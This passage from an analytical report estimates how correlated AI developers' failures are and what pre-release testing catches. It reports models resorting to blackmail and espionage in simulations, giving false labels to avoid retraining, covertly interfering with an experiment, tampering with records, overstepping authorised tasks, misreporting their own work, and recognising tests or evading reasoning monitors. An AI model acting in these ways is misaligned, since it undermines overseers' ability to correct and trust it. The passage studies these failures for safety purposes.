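The examples so far have assumed a risk correlation, usually 0.5 or 1. Measuring it directly for whole AI systems is hardly possible, because few companies develop the leading systems and catastrophic failures have been too rare to count. Researchers have instead measured how often different models fail on the same test question or misbehave in the same simulated situation.

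### Estimating ρ from paired failures

Suppose researchers give two systems the same 1,000 cases and each system fails 200 of them. If the failures were independent, both systems would fail about 40 of the same cases. If the failures always coincided, both would fail the same 200. If both in fact fail 100, that is 60 more than chance would produce, out of a possible 160 more, so the correlation is 60/160, or 0.375. In general, when each system fails with probability λ,

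ρ = (joint failure rate − λ²) / [λ(1 − λ)].

If the two systems' failure rates differ, λ₁λ₂ replaces λ², and √[λ₁(1 − λ₁)λ₂(1 − λ₂)] replaces the denominator. The correlation then can't reach 1. If one system fails 5 per cent of cases and the other fails 20 per cent, the correlation is at most 0.46, even when the second system also fails every case that the first one fails.

This estimate is about individual cases, while ρ in the two-firm model is about whole systems. One can connect them by treating each case as a possible fault. The estimate then helps a developer judge, after a rival's accident, how much more likely its own system is to have the same fault.

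Part of any such correlation arises because some cases are hard for every system. Suppose two systems each fail 40 per cent of the cases in the hard half of a test and none in the easy half, and their failures within the hard half are independent. They then fail together on 8 per cent of all cases, which gives a correlation of 0.25. But a developer who already knew which cases were hard would learn nothing about its own system from its rival's failures.

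### Mistakes on test questions

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time on the first leaderboard and 60 per cent on the second. Random choice would produce rates of 13 and 33 per cent respectively.

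After allowing for other characteristics, models from the same company agreed only 7 percentage points more often on the first leaderboard and 2 points more often on the second. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. Outsiders may therefore miss even a very close relationship between two systems.

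These percentages leave out how often two models fail the same question, so they are not estimates of ρ. Two models might always fail the same questions but in different ways. A rival's failure would then still be a good warning that a developer's own model has a problem, but a poor guide to what needs repair.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how much models agree, correcting for accuracy because two very accurate models agree on most questions by chance alone. Their measure is zero when two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more capable the models were, the more alike their mistakes were. The difficulty of the questions explained little of this trend.

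Both studies used models that are now old. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested newer ones in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* and estimated ρ itself. They asked models to judge which of two responses was better and compared each verdict with a trusted label. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91 to 93 per cent of 400 pairs, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.42 to 0.68). At an error rate of 8 per cent, this means that when one model was wrong, each of the others was also wrong about 60 per cent of the time. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, where the models were right only 71 per cent of the time on average, the correlation was 0.60.

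To check whether these models were simply failing the hard cases, Hossain and colleagues also adjusted for difficulty, as measured by the errors of smaller models. Across six leading models, the average correlation barely changed on the first set of pairs and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on the safety pairs. Sharing a developer also made little difference. On the first set, the correlation was 0.40 between Google's Gemini models and 0.42 between leading models from different developers.

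Similar ability seems to matter more. The correlation between the errors of a leading model and those of a small open-weight one was only 0.07, although the maximum possible given their error rates was about 0.49. A leading developer can therefore probably learn more from the mistakes of a close competitor's model than from those of a much weaker one.

In a company preprint, *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found somewhat lower correlations. They averaged 0.46 between models of different families on a mix of mostly easy tests and 0.38 on a harder one. Within families they were slightly higher, at 0.53 and 0.40.

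Chen also shows that correlations between pairs don't determine how often three or more models fail together. If three systems each fail half of all cases, and the failures of any two are independent, all three might never fail the same case, or they might all fail the same quarter of cases. All 67 models in Chen's study failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, about two and a half times as many as a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations. Seventeen is a small number, but the result suggests that a fault could affect a whole industry more often than comparisons of two firms would indicate.

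Results vary more on other kinds of task. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between different small models' errors in rough numerical estimates. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. That figure probably overstates how many flaws the models share, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction.

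*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found the opposite for two leading models. Across 62 tasks, the correlation between Claude's and Gemini's deviations was only 0.12, while the correlation averaged 0.90 for a group of weaker models. Claude and Gemini performed best in this study, so this also conflicts with the finding that better models make more similar mistakes. But with 62 tasks, the true correlation between Claude and Gemini could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.36.

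A correlation of 0.4 to 0.6 seems a reasonable estimate for ordinary mistakes by leading models of similar ability. That range includes the 0.5 used in many of the earlier examples and is well below the perfect correlation that makes free-riding most attractive.

### Unsafe behaviour across developers

Safety tests give more direct evidence about the behaviour that worries developers. In 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, which tested 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers in simulated workplaces. Models from different developers sometimes resorted to blackmail or corporate espionage when their goals required it. Anthropic took this consistency as a sign that the risk was more fundamental than a quirk of one company's approach, in a passage that *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints.

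The blackmail rates were less consistent. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) gives a range of 79 to 96 per cent, but *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports 9 per cent for OpenAI's o3 and 1 per cent for o4-mini, so the range can't cover every model Anthropic has tested. Anthropic had to modify the scenario for these two models, so their rates are not strictly comparable with the others.

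In the pilot exercise, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models in the summer of 2025. Anthropic's half compared GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies' models flattered users, though o3 did so least. In long conversations, models from both companies sometimes came to endorse a user's apparent delusions, especially Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1. All six models also occasionally leaked information to expose what looked like serious wrongdoing.

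The models differed more in their willingness to help with misuse. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often gave detailed help with plainly harmful requests. Claude Opus 4 resisted more, and Claude Sonnet 4 was about as cautious as o3. On this measure, o3 was closer to a competitor's model than to GPT-4.1, which came from the same company.

Anthropic found a similar pattern when it compared 13 models using Petri, its automated auditing tool. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had among the lowest scores for misaligned behaviour, at about 0.15, while GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored between 0.42 and 0.44. GPT-5 and GPT-4o are both OpenAI models, so knowing a model's developer was not enough to predict how it would behave.

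These comparisons soon go out of date. When OpenAI (2025) published its half of the exchange, it reported that GPT-5, released after the tests, had already improved substantially on sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users. Bowman and colleagues reported progress on misuse in Claude Opus 4.1. Two systems that once failed alike may stop doing so if only one developer fixes the fault.

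In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran new simulations with models from six developers. In one, an AI research agent had moral objections to an experiment its team had told it to run. In another, a company founder wanted an agent's help in hiding a payment to himself. In a third, the researchers asked models to label transcripts in which another model had refused an instruction, and told them that the developer would use truthful labels to train such refusals away. The table gives results for six of the models, with 20 runs per model in the first two simulations and 90 labels per model in the third.

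| Model | Interfered with the experiment | Did so secretly | Tampered with company records | Gave a false label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 82% |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 8 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 12% |
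| Kimi K2.6 | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 14% |

Models from every developer interfered with the experiment in some runs, but almost all the secret interference came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which gave the fewest false labels. The two Claude models rarely or never tampered with records but usually gave false labels. A single correlation could not describe how alike the models were across these different kinds of failure.

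Models from the same developer also resembled each other in how often they gave false labels, a similarity that was weak or absent in the studies of test questions. The five Claude models in that simulation gave false labels between 62 and 86 per cent of the time. This behaviour may depend on values that a developer trains into its own models, whereas factual mistakes may come from data and methods shared across the industry.

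These results probably make the developers' models look more different than they are. Lynch and colleagues searched for failures by trying scenarios on particular models. In the labelling simulation, every refusal came from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and concerned matters that Claude models often treat as morally important. Another developer's models might fail just as often in a scenario built around their own habits. The samples are also small, so a model that never failed in 20 runs could still have a true failure rate of up to about 16 per cent.

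How alike the models look also depends on what counts as a failure. Lynch and colleagues ran the fraud scenario on 13 models. Eleven tampered with records at least once, but only six did so in more than half of their runs. Nearly all the models share the fault if a single instance could cause a catastrophe, but only about half have it to a serious degree if a developer can catch occasional lapses.

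Comparing incidents outside a simulation is harder still. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) found that AI agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21 per cent), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs (3 per cent). But most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity, and some later agents built on what an earlier one had left behind, so the runs were not independent. The counts show that models from both developers can act this way, but they are weak evidence about which developer's models do so more often.

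### Rare and severe failures

Even a good estimate of how often ordinary mistakes coincide may be almost useless for judging how often catastrophic ones do. Suppose two systems each fail 20 per cent of the cases in a test, and in each system one case in 1,000 exposes a severe fault. If the severe faults always coincided rather than never, the joint failure rate would rise by only 0.1 percentage points and the estimated correlation by about 0.006. In most tests, a difference that small would be indistinguishable from sampling error.

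Researchers could test only for severe faults, but they would see very few failures. If each of two systems fails one case in 1,000 and the correlation between their failures is 0.5, both would fail the same case about five times in 10,000. At a correlation of 0.3, this would happen about three times, and chance could easily produce a difference of two.

The form of the test can also affect how many failures models share. When Chen asked graduate-level science questions without offering a choice of answers, the share that every model failed rose to 12.7 per cent. Severe failures may also require conditions that a list of questions leaves out. In Anthropic's half of the exchange, some harmful requests succeeded only after several attempts, and some models endorsed delusions only after a long conversation. Models that give the same answers in an exam can still respond differently to a persistent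 attacker.

### Similar models in different products

Customers use a product that combines a model with filters, monitoring and access rules. Differences in these added parts can make two systems fail differently even if their underlying models fail in exactly the same way.

Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that two developers' models both have a particular fault, and otherwise neither has it. Each developer adds a safeguard that contains the fault half the time, independently of the other's. Each product is then unsafe with probability 10 per cent, and both are unsafe with probability 5 per cent. The correlation falls from 1 for the models to 0.44 for the products. If each safeguard works 90 per cent of the time, it falls to 0.08. The correlation would fall less if the two firms shared an outside filter or tester.

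Safeguards can have a large effect. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* describes an experiment by Gomez in which an externally governed channel for reporting concerns cut the blackmail rate across ten models from 39 per cent to 1 per cent. A developer with such a channel might learn little about its own product from blackmail by a similar model without one.

During the exchange between Anthropic and OpenAI, both companies relaxed some external filters and tested models through the interfaces that software developers use. Bowman and colleagues warn that many of their findings would not apply to ChatGPT. For instance, the misuse they saw with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 came after background instructions had encouraged the models to cooperate. A company that doesn't let customers write such instructions could offer the same model with less of this risk.

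The failures that appear also depend on who uses the model, as they do in a limited release. A company that sells a model mainly for programming might see few of the long, personal conversations in which models have endorsed delusions, so its product could have a good safety record even if the model had the same fault.

### When to rely on a rival's result

A developer learns most from a rival's failure when both firms share its cause. The evidence for this is strongest for mistakes of knowledge and judgement, including judgements about which response is safe. If a false claim or misleading argument leads one leading model to a wrong answer, other developers should expect a good chance that it will do the same to theirs. A fault in a base model or supplier that both firms use can affect both systems even more directly.

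When a rival's AI agent takes an unsafe action, this is better evidence that such an action can happen than of how often it will. A developer can run the same scenario on its own model to test directly whether it fails the same way, which is usually easier than waiting for another release. It should also vary the scenario, since the original may have been built around the rival's weaknesses.

A rival's good record on misuse is weak evidence that another firm's product is safe from misuse, unless the two products have similar safeguards, customers and access rules. An incident is more useful, because it shows that someone wanted to misuse such a system and found a way. How far the danger extends to the other firm's product depends on whether the same method would get past its safeguards.

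No good estimate of the correlation ρ exists for rare catastrophes, but a developer doesn't need a precise one to take a warning seriously. Suppose it puts each firm's risk at 1 per cent and thinks the correlation is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.7. The updating formulas are linear in ρ, so it can use the average, 0.4. A catastrophe at its rival would then raise its estimate of its own risk from 1 per cent to about 41 per cent. Even if it were sure the correlation was only 0.1, the estimate would rise to 11 per cent. At the average correlation, a safe release by the rival would lower the estimate only from 1 per cent to 0.6 per cent, which gives the developer little reason to test its own system less.

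## What testing before release finds and misses

A firm with better tests has less need to learn from a rival. The examples so far have treated the detection rate β as a known number, but no developer can state that number for its tests as a whole. Recent releases suggest that the rate differs greatly from one kind of fault to another.

### When a test is worth a delay

Choi and colleagues begin with a single firm that can release its system early or test it first. They show that the option to test changes the firm's decision only if the detection rate is above δ/(1 + δ), where δ is the weight given to the later period. When the two periods count equally, this threshold is 50 per cent.

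Testing costs the firm half of its sales, because a safe system earns two periods of profit if the firm releases it early and only one if the firm tests it first. Testing therefore has to remove at least half of the expected liability to make up for the lost profit. If it removes less, any system worth releasing after a clean test is worth even more if the firm releases it at once.

The table shows what a firm with a liability of 5 should do at different prior risks when the periods count equally.

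| Detection rate | Release at once if the risk is | Test first if the risk is | Never release if the risk is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or less | Below 29% | No level | Above 29% |
| 70% | Below 22% | 22–40% | Above 40% |
| 90% | Below 18% | 18–67% | Above 67% |
| 100% | Below 17% | Above 17% | No level |

A better test mostly helps with systems the firm would otherwise have abandoned, and has much less effect on systems that are probably safe. If the risk is below one in six, even a perfect test isn't worth delaying release by a whole period, because this firm expects to profit from every period on the market.

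The 50 per cent threshold follows from the assumption that testing takes up half of the time in which the product could earn money, so it shouldn't be read as a minimum standard for real tests. If an unsafe release costs the same whenever it happens, the threshold is the share of the product's earning time that the test takes up. A test that takes a tenth of that time can therefore be useful if it catches more than 10 per cent of unsafe systems. With this shorter test, the detection rate that justifies the delay falls from 80 per cent to 16 per cent for a firm with a prior risk of 20 per cent and a liability of 5. This helps to explain why developers run many quick, imperfect tests before a release but find a long additional round of testing harder to justify.

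### Why better tests don't steadily reduce the distortions

Choi and colleagues find that as tests' detection rate rises, each distortion caused by competition usually becomes more likely at first and then less likely (Proposition 9(iv)).

The earlier examples with perfect correlation show why. In them, the prior risk is 60 per cent, liability is 1 and the periods count equally. The table shows how much combined profit the firms lose because each decides for itself when to release.

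| Detection rate | Loss when the first-mover share is 60% | Loss when the first-mover share is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.106 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.016 | 0 |
| 90% | 0 | 0.086 |
| 95% | 0 | 0, or 0.142 if each expects the other to release early |
| 100% | 0 | 0, or 0.200 if each expects the other to release early |

With the smaller first-mover share, the loss comes from free-riding, and it shrinks as better tests make waiting more profitable.

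With the larger share, the loss comes from the race to the bottom. As tests improve, both firms keep releasing early and fall further short of what they could have earned by waiting. Eventually tests become good enough for each firm to wait if it trusts the other to wait too.

The one exception to this rise and fall is when the prior risk is only slightly above one half and the first-mover share is large. Both firms then release early however good their tests are. For example, at a risk of 52 per cent and a first-mover share of 90 per cent, perfectly correlated firms would earn more by waiting once the detection rate passed about 96 per cent, but neither would wait even if the tests were perfect. In such cases, better testing only makes a race to the bottom more likely. Preventing the race would mean changing the firms' reasons for releasing early as well as their tests.

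### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how this version got through the company's checks.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that, together, the changes had weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

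Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual automated tests, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI decided that the users' response outweighed the testers' doubts, and later called that decision "the wrong call."

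OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. But none of this work had yet produced a test that a model had to pass before release. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mainly with harm by malicious users. The automated tests had a detection rate close to zero for sycophancy, however well they worked for other faults.

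Passing the user trial may have been evidence that the update was flattering. People often like flattery, so a trial that measures approval may pass a flattering update more readily than a balanced one. If users approved of 90 per cent of flattering updates and 60 per cent of balanced ones, their approval would multiply the odds that an update was flattering by 1.5, raising an initial risk of 20 per cent to 27 per cent. In the model of Choi and colleagues, a pass can never raise the estimated risk, because a safe system always passes. OpenAI had also used user ratings to train the new version, so the trial partly repeated the measurement that had helped to cause the problem.

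The testers' unease was better evidence, though far from conclusive. If testers have such doubts about 60 per cent of faulty updates and 20 per cent of sound ones, their doubts raise a 20 per cent risk of a fault to 43 per cent. A company wouldn't want to cancel every release that raised such doubts, but it would have good reason to investigate them.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. That night it changed the standing instructions ChatGPT gives the model, which reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The release exposed within days a fault that earlier tests had missed, and OpenAI could reverse it, much as the two-period model assumes, but it couldn't take back advice that people had already followed. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the same week,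 put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised that behavioural problems, including deception and unreliability, could block a release even when the evidence was hard to measure. It also promised to give more weight to testers' impressions, improve its user trials, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before other users. Some of the gap in testing arose because people's use of ChatGPT had changed. OpenAI said that using it for deeply personal advice had become much more common within a year, so tests that had once covered most uses no longer did.

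Other developers could see this failure, but it's harder to tell whether it changed their tests. In the summer of 2025, soon after the GPT-4o release, Anthropic tested both its own models and OpenAI's for sycophancy. The release may have prompted this, or Anthropic may have been planning to test for sycophancy anyway.

### Tests that resemble real use, and models that notice the difference

Developers can narrow the gap by building tests from what users actually do. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and reports in its safety overview that the model handled difficult requests drawn from real use more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers publish the results of their safety tests in documents called system cards. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results for GPT-6.1 Terra, a later model in the series, on cases flagged by users. But such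 cases come from people who were using earlier models, so they can't show what people will ask of a new model once they discover what it can do.

Two reasonable tests can also rank the same models in opposite orders. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect restrictions and stay within its authorised task, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. But the UK AI Security Institute found that Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains in a simulation, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Both findings could be correct, since a model may become more obedient in most situations and more dangerous in a few. A developer that saw only one of these results would have been misled about how the new model compared with the old one.

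On 9 September, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to warn that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. The company advised readers to consider the results together with the failures that remained, the limits of its monitoring, and signs that the model could tell when it was being tested.

This last problem, called evaluation awareness, can make a test less informative even if the test otherwise closely resembles real use. Suppose a test catches 70 per cent of unsafe systems that don't recognise it, but half of all unsafe systems recognise it and behave well. The test then catches 35 per cent of all unsafe systems. If the prior risk that a system is unsafe is 60 per cent, a clean test lowers that risk to 49 per cent, but the firm may think it has fallen to 31 per cent.

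The problem seems to be growing, at least at OpenAI. In November 2026 the company released GPT-6.2 Astra. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes its system card as saying that the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. On most alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer intends, the two models scored about the same. He argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to mislead more as models improve.

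The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave worse elsewhere, and a model that says it suspects a test may be no more suspicious than one that doesn't say so. But he is right that equal scores are less reassuring if the newer model is better at recognising tests. To measure the effect, a developer would have to compare the model's behaviour in recognisable tests with its behaviour in situations it takes to be real.

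### The release of GPT-6.1 Astra that didn't happen

Tests sometimes stop a release. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model showed more deceptive behaviour in internal tests than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without asking.

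OpenAI had reduced what it called "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task became difficult. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described a trade-off, in which a model that persists may also continue when it should stop and ask for permission. Mint reports that GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes used outside tools when this was unsafe.

In the GPT-4o case in 2025, OpenAI said that it used its tests for deception mainly to track progress, not to block releases, but in 2026 deception was one of its reasons for holding a model back. That fits its promise to treat bad behaviour as a reason to stop, although one case doesn't show how consistently it does so. After its agents attacked Hugging Face that summer, OpenAI also had a particular reason to look for models that exceeded their authorised tasks.

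OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra had a commercial cost. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, Anthropic launched a new model, Sonnet 5.5, on the same day. The fear of coming second evidently didn't stop OpenAI from shelving the model, though that fear was probably weaker because OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on the market.

OpenAI kept the shelved model as a basis for further training. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months after abandoning the earlier version. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had paused training its most capable systems and had only recently resumed, after cutting off the models' internet access.

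The delay doesn't seem to have fixed every problem of the kind that caused it. In the passage that thezvi quotes, OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This resembles the shelved model's failure to describe its actions accurately. But the comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, so GPT-6.2 Astra could still be a large improvement on the shelved model.

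Counting GPT-6.1 Astra as a success for testing and GPT-4o as a failure doesn't give a reliable detection rate, because the two kinds of case come to light differently. Users may discover a serious fault that testing missed. When a company stops a release because of test results, nobody finds out how much harm the release would have done, and the company may never announce the decision. OpenAI did announce its decision about Astra, which gave its rivals a warning.

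### If both firms trusted the same test

Suppose a rival's system passed a test, went on sale and then failed, and a firm's similar system has just passed the same test. According to the earlier calculations, the firm's clean result can still offset part of the bad news. The strongest objection to relying on that result is that the test missed a dangerous fault in the rival's system and may have missed the same fault in the firm's.

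Choi and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the tests err independently. The example with a prior risk of 60 per cent and a risk correlation of 0.5 shows how much the assumption can matter. Of 1,000 pairs of firms, both systems are unsafe in 480, and only the rival's is unsafe in another 120. If the tests detect 70 per cent of unsafe systems, the rival's unsafe system passes in 144 of the first group and 36 of the second.

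If the tests miss faults independently, the firm's own unsafe system also passes in about 43 of those 144 pairs. In the other 36 pairs, its system is safe and passes. After two clean tests and the rival's failure, the risk is 43 out of 79, or 55 per cent. But if the test has a fully shared blind spot, it misses the faults in both systems whenever it misses them in one. All 144 unsafe systems then pass, and the risk is 144 out of 180, or 80 per cent, the same as before the firm ran its own test.

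Even a partly shared blind spot can change the decision. The table shows the firm's risk when its rival's system passed testing and then failed, and its own system has passed. The first column gives the correlation between the tests' misses when both systems are unsafe.

| Correlation between misses | Risk when β = 0.7 | Risk when β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 29% |
| 0.25 | 66% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 69% |
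| 1 | 80% | 80% |

With a liability of 1, the firm should release only if the risk is below 50 per cent. A test that catches 90 per cent of unsafe systems is good enough only if the correlation between its misses is below about 0.17. A firm that treats the tests as independent could therefore make the wrong decision.

Simple doubt about the test's quality has a similar effect. Suppose the firm thinks the test is equally likely to catch 90 per cent of unsafe systems or only 50 per cent, which gives an expected detection rate of 70 per cent. A bad test is five times as likely as a good one to have missed the fault in the rival's system, so after the rival's failure the expected rate falls to 57 per cent. If the firm's own system then passes the test, the risk that it is unsafe is 63 per cent, instead of the 55 per cent it would be if the expected rate had stayed at 70. A rival's success wouldn't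 restore much confidence in the test, because a safe system would have passed a bad test too.

Firms can share a blind spot even if they hire different testers. They may use the same public tests, or have the same idea of what a dangerous system looks like. Tests that appear different could also have the same blind spot because of evaluation awareness, since a model that detects one artificial situation may detect another.

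A firm responding to a rival's failure therefore needs to find out what caused it and build a test for that cause, rather than repeat the old test. Before relying on the new test, the firm should check that it catches the fault in a system known to have it. For the GPT-4o update, OpenAI could do this by running the test on both the faulty version and the one it restored. A competitor would have to rely on published examples or train a small model to behave the same way.

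After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model will exceed its intended task when that task is very difficult or impossible, according to Fast Company Middle East. The failure was OpenAI's own, but a rival that knew enough about the incident could build a similar test.

After the incident, OpenAI also tested its existing safeguards against the attack. In its account of preparing GPT-6 Astra for release, OpenAI says it believes the safeguards it then used for public products would have prevented the incident. If so, a rival should worry less about OpenAI's products than about the conditions in which OpenAI was testing its models. But an outsider can't easily check this claim, and a safeguard that would have stopped one past attack may not stop a different one.

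Passing the new test can justify a release only if the rival's fault was the main danger. Suppose the rival's failure implies that 80 out of 100 systems like the firm's are unsafe, as with a fully shared blind spot, and that the new test catches the rival's fault 90 per cent of the time. If all 80 unsafe systems have that fault, eight pass along with the 20 safe ones, so passing lowers the risk that a system is unsafe from 80 to 29 per cent. If only 60 have it and the other 20 are unsafe for different reasons, 26 unsafe systems pass and the risk is still 57 per cent.

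If the new test finds the fault, the firm can try to repair it, but it then needs new cases to check the repair, because a model trained on the test's own examples may learn to pass them while keeping the underlying fault. When OpenAI revised the GPT-6 Astra card, it clarified which of its alignment tests it had built after training the model. Those tests give better evidence that good behaviour extends beyond the training examples, though the model may still recognise them as tests.

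## How rivals' failures become known and what other firms do

A rival's failure can only help a developer that hears about it in time and acts on it. The best evidence on both points comes from drug companies, which register their trials publicly and often test similar drugs at the same time.

### When a rival's drug trial fails

*Trials and Terminations* (Krieger, 2021) examines what companies did with their own phase II drug projects after a rival's drug failed in phase II or III. It covers projects in phase II trials between 1997 and 2014, using a commercial database that records when each project advanced or stopped. Phase II is usually the first serious test of whether a drug works and is safe for people with the disease. Only about a third of projects go on to phase III, and 16 per cent win approval in the United States.

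Two similar drugs might fail at about the same time because they share a flaw, even if neither company watches the other. To separate this from learning, Krieger used a difference-in-differences method, which compares the change in abandonment rates among projects whose rivals had failed with the change among projects without such news. Krieger also repeated the analysis on projects less likely to have been about to fail anyway, and concluded that simultaneous failures did not explain the results.

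| The rival's failed project | What changed for the other company | Rate at which it abandoned its own project |
|---|---|---|
| Same disease, same technology | A warning about its drug, and one competitor fewer | More than doubled |
| Different disease, same technology | A warning about its drug | Rose by 18% |
| Same disease, different technology | One competitor fewer | No change on average |

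In the model of Choi and colleagues, a firm that waits gets both a warning and a larger market when its rival fails. In practice, drug companies seem to have given the warning more weight. After a rival's failure in the same disease, they held on to their projects more firmly only where there was little competition and the failed drug used a different technology. If they had mainly cared about winning the rival's customers, they would probably have done so in other cases too.

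A rival's failure was a much weaker warning when the two drugs treated different diseases. Patients with an aggressive cancer may accept side effects that would rule out a drug for a milder illness. Krieger also cites a study of 142 projects at AstraZeneca, in which about half of the safety failures in clinical trials came from the drug's action on its intended target and half from its effects elsewhere in the body. A rival drug aimed at the same target could well have the same target-related problems without the others.

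Companies with drugs in the final stage of trials reacted less to any news about rivals, probably because they had more evidence of their own. That fits the earlier result that a firm with a better test has less to learn from a rival's release.

These companies mostly didn't wait for each other. Krieger notes that patents, long development times and expensive trials push them to race and give them very little reason to wait. They ran their trials in parallel and stopped when a rival's result gave them cause. They also seemed more willing to test risky drugs when more rivals were working on the same technology, since any of those rivals might provide an early warning that saved them the rest of the cost. The chance to learn from others therefore encourages a company to start a trial rather than free-ride by waiting, because the company can abandon the trial partway through. An AI developer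 that released a system in stages might behave similarly, but the two-period model doesn't let a developer stop partway through a release.

Krieger's rough estimate is that companies would have spent 3.7 per cent more total time on phase II trials, measured in quarters, if they had not learned from each other's failures. That would have tied up more than two billion dollars. The study shows what companies did after a failure but not whether they were right, and some may have given up on drugs that would have worked.

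Few companies say publicly that a rival's failure changed their minds, but NewLink Genetics did. After the drug company Incyte announced in 2018 that its cancer drug epacadostat had failed, NewLink stopped a melanoma trial of a similar drug and cited that failure. Bristol-Myers Squibb ended three trials of its own version, which it had acquired in a deal worth $1.25 billion.

Even in this industry, news of failures is incomplete. Companies announce discontinued projects in press releases and financial filings, which commercial services monitor for their subscribers. But some projects stop advancing without any announcement, and a full account of why a drug failed may appear years later or never.

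### After Uber's fatal crash

Self-driving cars are closer to AI products, but the evidence is a handful of public statements. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle driving itself killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Uber suspended its road tests. Toyota paused some of its own two days later and said the crash might have an emotional effect on its test drivers. Nvidia, which supplied computing hardware to Uber, confirmed on 27 March that it had paused its tests and said it wanted to learn from the accident. Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, said he was confident Waymo's cars could have handled the situation.

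Only Nvidia's reason clearly fits the kind of learning the model describes. Toyota was worried about its staff, regardless of what the crash implied about its cars. Krafcik in effect claimed that the correlation between Uber's risks and Waymo's was low, which outsiders had no good way to check. A pause in road testing also costs a company much less than delaying a product ready for sale.

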